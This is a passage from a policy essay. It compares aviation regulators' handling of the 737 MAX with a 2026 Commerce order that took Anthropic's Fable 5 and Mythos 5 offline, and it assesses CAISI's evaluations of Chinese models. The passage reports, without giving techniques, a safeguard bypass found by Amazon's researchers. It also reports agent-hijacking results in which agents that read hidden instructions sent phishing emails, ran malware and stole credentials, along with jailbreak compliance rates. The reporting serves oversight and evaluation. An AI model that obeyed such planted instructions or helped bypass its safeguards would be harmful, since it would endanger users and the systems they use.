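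Letting Boeing employees act for the FAA makes sense because the people who designed a part usually understand it best. But an employee who judged a test inadequate might delay a project that her managers were under pressure to finish. Congressional investigators listed this "conflicted representation" among the main factors behind the 737 MAX crashes, along with production pressure and concealment, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

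The failure centered on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing let MCAS move part of the tail about four times as far as first planned. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and most pilots didn't know it existed. Key FAA officials did not know how powerful it had become when they certified the aircraft in March 2017. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what pilots need to learn. Even a regulator with a perfect mandate can certify a dangerous aircraft if it doesn't know what the manufacturer has changed.

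On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, and all 189 people on board died. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had told pilots what to do if MCAS misfired, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction.

In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority staff blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". They also found that some FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, more than 20 years after Congress had put safety first.

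### Three days in March 2019

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. China's aviation regulator grounded the model the next morning. It said that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed shortly after takeoff, with certain similarities, and that it had zero tolerance for safety hazards. The FAA told foreign regulators the same day that the MAX remained airworthy.

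Britain, the European Union, Singapore and Australia suspended flights of the aircraft on 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review had found no systemic performance problem and no basis for a grounding, and that no other regulator had supplied data that would justify one. On 13 March refined satellite tracking showed that the Ethiopian flight's path resembled Lion Air's, and investigators found physical evidence at the crash site that strengthened the link between the two crashes. Canada suspended flights that morning, and the United States did so in the afternoon.

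| Regulator | Grounded the MAX | Cleared its return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

The FAA's demand for data was defensible, because regulators who ground aircraft on a hunch will sometimes do it for political reasons, and American airlines had flown the MAX without a crash. But the two crashes were themselves data. If an ordinary modern airliner has one fatal accident in every five million flights, an equally safe MAX would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of two or more fatal crashes in the roughly half a million flights it had made. That calculation doesn't identify a cause, and it slightly overstates the evidence because some type of aircraft will eventually have early crashes by chance. The crashes were still a good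 reason to stop flying the MAX for a few days while investigators looked.

The FAA let the aircraft fly until someone showed a common cause, while China grounded it until someone ruled one out. Asking for data favors whatever is allowed to continue in the meantime, even though the request sounds neutral.

When regulators with different interests reach the same decision, there is much less reason to think that any one interest explains it. China had possible motives besides safety for grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, since it was in a trade war with the United States and a state-owned Chinese manufacturer was developing a competitor to the 737. But the grounding also idled nearly 100 aircraft belonging to Chinese airlines, the largest MAX fleet of any country. More importantly, Singapore and Australia had no such rivalry with Boeing and reached the same conclusion a day later.

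### The European review

Until 2019, foreign regulators usually accepted the FAA's findings on American aircraft after limited checks of their own. A US-EU agreement, in force since 2011, let the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rely on most of those findings, and let the FAA rely on EASA's for Airbus.

Within weeks of the Boeing 737 MAX's grounding, EASA told the FAA that it would approve the design changes itself, without delegating that work, and would carry out a broader review of the flight controls. Its own pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA cleared the MAX that November, and EASA followed ten weeks later with conditions of its own. It let crews silence a distracting false stall warning, barred the aircraft from one kind of precision landing, and secured Boeing's commitment to add another way of checking the sensor readings.

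EASA also oversees Airbus, Boeing's main rival, so Americans could have suspected its motives as readily as they suspected China's. It reduced that suspicion by publishing its reasons and asking for specific technical changes that outside engineers could assess. The FAA had already invited nine foreign regulators, including China's and Europe's, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. Their joint report in October 2019 found that FAA staff had not been sufficiently aware of how MCAS worked. The review gave the FAA's critics a way to check its work, though it did not restore the automatic trust the agency had lost.

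### Whether rewording a mandate is enough

The wording of the FAA's mission has not reliably predicted how quickly the agency acts. In June 1979, while it still had a duty to promote aviation, it grounded the American-made DC-10 less than two weeks after a crash in Chicago. In January 2013, under the newer wording, it grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery failures that killed nobody, and other regulators followed. In 2019, it grounded Boeing's 737 MAX only after most other regulators had. Three cases are too few to isolate the effect of the wording, but they suggest that leadership, available evidence and dependence on the manufacturer mattered more.

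Congress seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In December 2020 it left the FAA's mission unchanged but changed the delegation system, giving the agency a say over which Boeing employees could act on its behalf and letting it penalize managers who interfered with them. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died, and the FAA, which had become quicker to ground aircraft, grounded the affected ones the next day. But it was still missing serious defects, and investigators later concluded that its weak oversight of Boeing's factories had contributed to the accident.

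### An investigator that cannot give orders

Those investigators worked for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is the closest of these agencies to what CAISI could become. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't order an airline, a manufacturer or the FAA to do anything. It has no duty to promote aviation and no rules of its own to defend. In 1975 it became fully independent of the Transportation Department, because Congress thought that investigators should not work for the agencies they might have to criticize. It has five members with five-year terms, no more than three of them from the same party. (Those protections have limits, since President Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.)

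The Transportation Secretary has to answer the NTSB's recommendations to the department within 90 days and explain any refusal. This makes the board harder to ignore, but sometimes only slightly. In 1988, after a fire in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet, the NTSB urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in holds of that kind. The FAA decided that they would cost too much. Eight years later the ValuJet fire started in the same kind of hold, and the NTSB named the FAA's failure to require the equipment as one of the crash's causes. The FAA required it in 1998.

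The board was right and had no competing interest, but the regulator rejected its recommendation until 110 people died. The board's independence made its finding more credible but did not make anyone act on it. Publishing the recommendation left a record of who had refused it and why, which made it much harder to refuse a second time. When CAISI's superiors stop it from publishing findings about American models, there is no such record.

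### Where aviation differs from AI

Aviation regulators learn from crashes that everyone can see. After the two MAX crashes, they had wreckage, recordings of the last minutes of each flight, and millions of flights by other aircraft for comparison. Elwell got the evidence he asked for within a day. An AI institute that demanded equally direct proof before calling a pause might not get it until after the disaster it was trying to prevent, and if that disaster were large enough, there would be no second one to compare it with. Its evidence would be more like the earthquake calculation of 1979 than the wreckage of 2019. Reports of smaller failures could fill part of the gap, but the offshore industry avoided providing such reports for years.

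Foreign regulators also started out trusting the FAA. A 1944 international convention requires countries to recognize each other's airworthiness certificates if they meet common minimum standards, and agreements like the one between the United States and the European Union go further. EASA could withdraw part of its reliance on the FAA because both sides already knew what that reliance covered. AI institutes have no common certificate to accept or reject, and a Chinese regulator suspicious of CAISI would not have decades of accurate American findings as a reason to trust it.

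China could also protect its passengers without American consent by keeping the MAX out of its airspace, and it could check that airlines obeyed by monitoring flights. The FAA's delay in March 2019 left most of the world's travelers exposed for no more than two days because other regulators could act without it. If CAISI hesitated over an American training run that other governments feared, those governments could close their markets to the finished model, but neither they nor their AI institutes could stop the run.

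## The June 2026 order that took an American firm's models offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, took two leading American AI models off the market a day after senior officials heard about a flaw in one of them. The FAA, by contrast, waited for physical evidence before it grounded the 737 MAX. Commerce used an export-control order, which forbids a company from giving a technology to foreign nationals without a license. The case is the best evidence so far on whether a government committed to American leadership would stop a leading American company.

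### The release and Amazon's warning

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In April the company had judged an earlier Mythos model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave that model only to selected organizations so they could fix their own software first. Mythos 5 also went only to such organizations. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that seem to seek help with a cyberattack.

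The government knew that Fable 5 was coming. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told officials the release date several times and that they had not objected.

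*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for Glasswing, and Anthropic later told the administration that about 50 more had joined. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

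Amazon's researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

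### The calls and the letter

Accounts of 12 June differ on how much chance Anthropic had to avoid the order. Officials said they spent hours asking the company to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, describes three calls in which Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but would not commit to a withdrawal. Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, cited an NSA review of Amazon's findings. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, later wrote that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Both sides therefore agree that the government first asked for a voluntary withdrawal and did not get one.

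Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. He required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, even one living in the United States, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

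A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back after reading the letter and realizing that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) also reports that Lutnick was acting at President Trump's direction.

### A narrow flaw in a dangerous model

The government's main argument was about the model behind the safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none had passed Mythos's level. Any model at that level, the official said, would have to go through the administration so that the government could strengthen its own defenses first. The Center for AI Safety explained that this concern was reasonable because Anthropic itself thought Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. If people could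 easily get around Fable 5's safeguards, releasing it carried much the same danger.

Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It later tested eight models, including several of its own weaker models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, on the one case in which Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw. All eight produced the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also argued that no developer can make a model resist every bypass, so recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop all new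 releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Outside experts largely sided with Anthropic on the technical point. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had been shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to its contents. Other cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other companies' leading models had the same weakness.

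In much of this argument, Anthropic was addressing what the bypass had yielded, while the government was worried about what it implied. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. By its account, Amazon's bypass had reached only that margin. An official could reasonably answer that someone who got that far within two days of the launch might reach the dangerous requests within a month. Settling this would have required evidence of how much harder a broad bypass was than a narrow one, and neither side published any.

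Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to make such disputes more orderly. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score close to zero on the first measure. The scale would be useful, but the companies drafting it sell or host the models it will be used to judge. CAISI, which has a duty to develop security guidelines, would be a more natural author.

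### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington over the first weekend. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. Press accounts suggested that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

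| Date in 2026 | What Commerce did | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Nothing | Open to the public | Open to selected partners |
| 12 June | Required a license for access by any foreign national | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Exempted a list of approved organizations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only | Still off | Open to more than 100 American companies and agencies |
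| 30 June | Lifted the controls on both models | Open to the public again from 1 July | Open to approved American organizations, with wider access still under discussion |

Lutnick retained discretion over the controls at each step. On 26 June he reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

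The figure of 99 per cent means that Anthropic closed the hole Amazon had found, but it is little evidence about holes that nobody has found yet. If officials did begin by demanding safeguards without any holes, they later settled for much less. They may have learned from the engineers that the first demand was unreasonable, which would be to their credit. But Lutnick's first letter applied "until further notice" and, unlike a call for a pause, gave no condition for ending the controls, so Anthropic had to discover the condition by negotiating.

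### What CAISI did

CAISI did not make the decision to restrict the models. Lutnick signed the order on the President's instructions, and Jassy had taken his warning to the Treasury. It is much less clear whether CAISI's tests influenced the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that such work belonged to CAISI. This implies that CAISI supplied the basis for the order. But the officials who spoke to Amodei on 12 June had cited the NSA.

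CAISI's role in lifting the controls is better documented, though both accounts of it are second-hand. The US official who spoke to Axios said CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

Both accounts can be true, because safeguards can stop nearly every attack and still have a gap worth closing. But Anthropic was describing the old safeguards as well as the new ones, and the government had just forced the models with the old safeguards off the market. If the company reported the researchers' opinion accurately, they may have formed it only after the order, which would mean Commerce acted before its own experts had finished. Otherwise, they already held it on 12 June, and Commerce either didn't ask them or overruled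 them.

CAISI could clear this up, but it appears to have published nothing about Fable 5. Administration officials had told it to stop publishing model reports days before the order. The public therefore learned CAISI's opinion from the company it was examining and from an anonymous official, and each shared the part that helped their side. CAISI had still been able to publish an evaluation of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, that spring, and NIST's list of the center's news included it in early June.

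A short public statement from CAISI would have been enough. CAISI could have said whether the bypass gave an attacker anything that other models didn't, and what Anthropic had to change, without describing the technique. Foreign governments and rival developers would then have had a technical finding to examine. Issuing the statement would also have been useful practice for calling for a pause, which depends on the same kind of statement.

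The settlement may also have made CAISI's position more awkward. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. CAISI has about $10 million a year and could use the computing power, but it might come to depend on a company it tests.

### Why export controls can't stop a training run

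Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a license. Kessler said such letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary license applications. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented.

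The legal basis is doubtful. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but his order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. Export rules treat the release of a technology to a foreigner in California as an export, but a person who uses Fable 5 sends questions and receives answers without ever seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce has treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these controls.

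Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, so access amounts to release. The essay calls this argument doubtful because the rules exempt compiled software from the same restriction, even though engineers can work out its source code with great effort. One company sued over the order on 23 June.

The department might have had a stronger legal basis if it had kept a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the export-control list. It rescinded that rule in May 2025 and complained that the rule had "stifled American innovation". A year later it had no general rule for dangerous models, partly because it had wanted to help the industry, so it had to improvise one for a single company.

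Even if the order had been legally sound, it would not have halted development, because its reported terms did not stop Anthropic from training a successor to Fable 5. It did affect work inside the company, since many foreign employees needed the models and none could use them for two weeks. A future order could cover the weights of an unfinished model. That would be easier to defend in court, because employees who handle the weights probably do receive the technology. It would also slow a laboratory with many foreign researchers, though American citizens and lawful residents could still finish training the model.

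Anthropic cut off American customers partly because it could not check its users' nationality. A developer that could might have kept selling to Americans, whatever Lutnick intended, so companies that fear another letter now have a reason to build nationality checks.

### Would another company have received the same letter?

Amazon had conflicting interests in the outcome. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, by Herrera and Nolan's count, and it sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, but it also develops models of its own. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter. Amazon's warning is more believable because the company stood to lose from it as an investor, though it also stood to gain as a competitor. Axios did not name the other companies that called, so their motives are impossible to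 assess.

A government can make good use of a tip from a company with a stake in the outcome if someone without a stake checks it first. About a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter, which left little time for checking. A company that wanted to hurt a rival could conclude that the government might act on its tip with little checking.

The threshold the official described to Axios would be neutral if the government applied it to every model as capable as Mythos. Some evidence suggests it did. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners because of its advanced capabilities. OpenAI agreed, but said this should not become "the long-term default". By 26 June, Anthropic and OpenAI were each restricting their newest cyber-capable model to organizations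 the government had approved.

OpenAI had reached that point through a request before its release, however, and Anthropic through a legal order after its own. If the official account is right, they were treated differently only because Anthropic had refused a request and OpenAI had not. But no developer could have known the threshold in advance, since an anonymous official disclosed it only after the order. The government may have applied one rule to everyone, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

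Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department gives them reason to be suspicious. The department wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American business. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge, Rita Lin, suspended the designation later that month, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

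On 27 August Lin permanently blocked the designation. MeriTalk reported that she found the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and denied it due process, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. *US judge's forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word* (Whitford, 2026) pointed out that related litigation was still pending and the government could appeal.

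Lin's ruling concerns the Pentagon's designation, so it doesn't show that Commerce's June order was also retaliation. But the President directed both actions, and the government justified both by citing national security. People who know that a court rejected the first justification will reasonably want more evidence for the second.

One official's remarks add to the suspicion. Anthropic had asked Moussouris to review Amazon's report, and the official told Axios that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat", according to Fortune (2026). An unnamed source suggested that choosing her may have contributed to the order. A reviewer's politics don't affect whether a bypass is dangerous. If they influenced the decision at all, Commerce held Anthropic to a different test from the one it would have applied to a company with better political connections.

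On the other hand, officials don't seem to have wanted to ruin Anthropic. The company had filed for a stock-market listing on 1 June, and a long shutdown could have done it enormous damage, but Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. Bessent, who received Amazon's warning, had earlier worked with the White House chief of staff to repair relations with Anthropic. Even Sacks, who had once accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win favorable regulation, wrote that first weekend that the problem should be easy to resolve. Most plausibly, officials had a real security concern but were less patient with Anthropic than they would have been with a company they trusted.

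### What the order cost the American lead

The order counts against the view that Washington would never stop a leading American company. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the administration took it offline three days after its release, knowing that this would embarrass American industry. Critics immediately said the order would help China, and House members wrote to Commerce on 18 June with questions about American competitiveness (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Some officials also seem to have thought the danger justified a commercial loss. The CIA director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on the day the controls ended.

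But the loss was mainly commercial. Anthropic could continue training throughout, so the order did not reduce its technical lead as a one-sided halt to training would. A government that accepts 18 days of lost sales at one company might still refuse to let a four-month lead shrink to two months. The order also restricted foreigners, so it could serve American leadership by keeping a powerful tool out of other countries' hands. It is therefore a weaker example of a government deciding against its own interest than it first appears.

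Officials also described the outcome as a gain for American leadership. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes a Commerce spokesman as saying, when Mythos 5 partly returned, that the department had worked to ensure America "remains the global leader in AI" while protecting its security. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to approve Fable 5 and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", and he mentioned ensuring "alignment across the US Government". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) interprets the last phrase as alignment with US interests, but Lutnick may have meant only that the agencies now agreed. Neither he nor the spokesman gave a test result that would explain to a foreign government why a model considered too dangerous for its citizens on 12 June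 was cleared for them by 1 July.

American developers have more reason than before to take a request from Washington seriously. Executive Order 14409 makes early government testing voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. If CAISI called for a pause, an American company might stop even if it doubted the finding, because a letter from Commerce might come next.

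## Whether foreign developers would accept a US pause call

The Commerce Department can't threaten a laboratory in Beijing with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. A Chinese developer would decide for itself whether to believe CAISI, and it would probably look first at how CAISI has treated Chinese models.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss) and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including some that were public and others that CAISI had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

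The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

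CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. GPT-5-mini performed similarly to the best DeepSeek model and cost 35 per cent less on average, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented all this as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested one Chinese company's models and none from any other foreign country, so its results couldn't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. The researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.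 Lutnick's phrase spread further, and South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) put "adversary AI" near the top.

### Later reports on Chinese models

CAISI's later reports were plainer, and none of them came with a statement from Lutnick. In December 2025 CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. The model beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests and on a test of graduate-level science, which CAISI reported in its table but not in its summary. CAISI also found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 per cent when questioned in English.

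In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It also found that V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) was the most favorable to a Chinese developer. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it was released. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

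The GLM-5.2 assessment also lists Z.ai's revenue and stock-market value, because CAISI tracks foreign competitors as well as testing their models. CAISI did not test for political narratives in this assessment or the one of V4. Representative Khanna had complained about this omission, but Chinese engineers may find the reports easier to trust without such tests.

### Were the comparisons fair?

CAISI's methods were fairer than Lutnick's language. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, it downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers, so it tested what a company would get by hosting a model itself. It used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through online services. It first checked its GLM-5.2 setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. It also used Z.ai's recommended mathematics prompt, without which the model would have scored 5 to 10 per cent lower.

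Safeguards are harder to equalize. CAISI measured the American models' full capabilities by testing versions with their outer safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. For the security tests, it used the public versions, which have those safeguards on. It tested the Chinese models without outer safeguards because a company that downloads a model doesn't get any with it. This is the right comparison for a business choosing between an American service and a Chinese model on its own servers. It is less fair as a comparison of the developers, since Z.ai might add filters to its own service. CAISI acknowledged that testing that service might have given different results.

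The estimate of how many months China is behind comes from a statistical method originally developed for human exams. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all its results, then looks for an earlier American model of similar ability. V4's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was eight months older. On CAISI's scale, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. If V4 could solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

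DeepSeek's own tests put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates differ because they used different benchmarks. In CAISI's tests, V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points in hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another language, but beat it on all three mathematics tests. A single ability score doesn't show that variation. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is good reason to doubt that it picked tests V4 would fail.

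Outsiders can repeat only some of CAISI's tests. The Chinese models' weights are public, as are many of the benchmarks, and CAISI staff have worked to fix and extend AgentDojo, a public framework for hijacking tests. But PortBench is private, as are the hijacking and safeguard tests that CAISI used on GLM-5.2. CAISI has good reason to keep them private, since developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, but this also prevents DeepSeek from checking one of the results most damaging to it. Outsiders also can't get the American models with their safeguards off, so Z.ai could rerun some tests on GLM-5.2 but couldn't verify the American scores reported alongside its own.

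The reports are most lopsided in their choice of subject. American models appear in them mainly for comparison, with little discussion of their failures.

### The critics and the defense

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called CAISI's September 2025 evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He builds open models without safeguards, so he has a stake in the argument, but some of his objections are strong. He complained that CAISI's private benchmarks can't be verified, and that it looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias. He also accused CAISI of blurring the distinction between DeepSeek's app, which sends a user's data to China, and a downloaded model, which sends nothing.

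His complaint that CAISI left out other open models is weaker. CAISI did test gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, though that is only one American example. Its finding that R1-0528 was easy to jailbreak would matter even to someone who had downloaded the model and never sent data to China.

Hartford objects mainly to the conclusions officials drew and doesn't dispute most of the measurements. He accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak, sometimes repeat the Chinese government's views and do slightly worse on certain benchmarks. He attributes these results to lower spending on safety training and to Chinese data and censorship laws.

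The best defense of CAISI is that a measurement can be accurate whatever the tester hoped to find. CAISI's motives don't change how GLM-5.2 scores on a public test, and anyone who doubts the score can run the test again. Motives have more influence over which models CAISI tests, which results it puts in the summary and what a Commerce Secretary says about those results.

American politicians and commentators have also given Chinese developers reason to worry about how others will use CAISI's results. The Office of Senator Ted Budd presented his June letter about CAISI's reports as a way to "Maintain America's Competitive Edge", and in it Budd valued the DeepSeek findings for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". An article in Just Security, an American policy journal, cited CAISI's results to argue for restricting Chinese models, and complained that these models were displacing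 American open-source developers. A Chinese company that helped CAISI find a flaw could therefore help shut itself out of the American market.

Beijing appears to have made no official reply to the reports.

### Believing the numbers without following the advice

A foreign developer can trust CAISI's measurements and still refuse to pause. Z.ai, for example, has good reason to accept CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model available. Accepting that finding would not mean that Z.ai should let CAISI decide when to stop training its next model.

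A Chinese developer might also stop even if it thinks CAISI is dishonest, because its own engineers see the same dangerous behavior in their model or because the Chinese government orders it to. That government has its own evaluators and interests, so CAISI may have to convince Chinese officials before it can influence a Chinese company.

CAISI's record on Chinese models gives foreign developers some reason to trust its measurements. It had a motive to find fault with DeepSeek and Z.ai but still published results that favored them, which suggests that its staff report what they find. But a pause call would probably rest on tests of an unreleased American model, which no outsider could repeat. A Chinese developer would have to infer that those tests were accurate from CAISI's accuracy on models the developer could check.

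Whether the developer then stops depends largely on the terms of the pause. Suppose the leading American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rival, roughly the gap CAISI found between GLM-5.2 and an American model of similar overall ability. CAISI calls for a four-month halt, and both companies normally progress at the same speed. The table shows the American lead after those four months.

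| Terms of the pause | Chinese developer stops | Chinese developer continues |
|---|---|---|
| Binds only American firms | 6 months | 2 months |
| Binds everyone | 6 months | 2 months if nobody notices; 6 if the Americans notice at once and resume |
| Binds everyone, with export controls that halve the Chinese developer's pace | 6 months | 4 months if nobody notices; 8 if the Americans notice at once and resume |

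### If only American firms must stop

The Chinese developer gains four months on its rival by continuing. The American developer gives up most of its lead in return for a lower risk from its own run and perhaps better relations with Washington. A European developer is in much the same position as the Chinese one and can also use the time to catch up.

Nobody has asked the Chinese developer to stop, but CAISI's finding still gives it a useful warning. If its current run is six months behind, it may not yet be close to the danger, so it can continue until it approaches the level at which the Americans stopped and then decide whether to stop. The warning is unusually credible because the American government has accepted a loss to act on it.

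The developer's best evidence at that point would come from its own laboratory. If CAISI had published the test, the developer could run it on its own model and see whether its monitoring failed in the same way. If it did, the developer would no longer need to trust CAISI. If it didn't, the developer might reasonably conclude that the problem was specific to the American company's monitoring.

The obvious drawback for Washington is that the Chinese company would have almost caught up by the time it had to decide.

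### If everyone must stop
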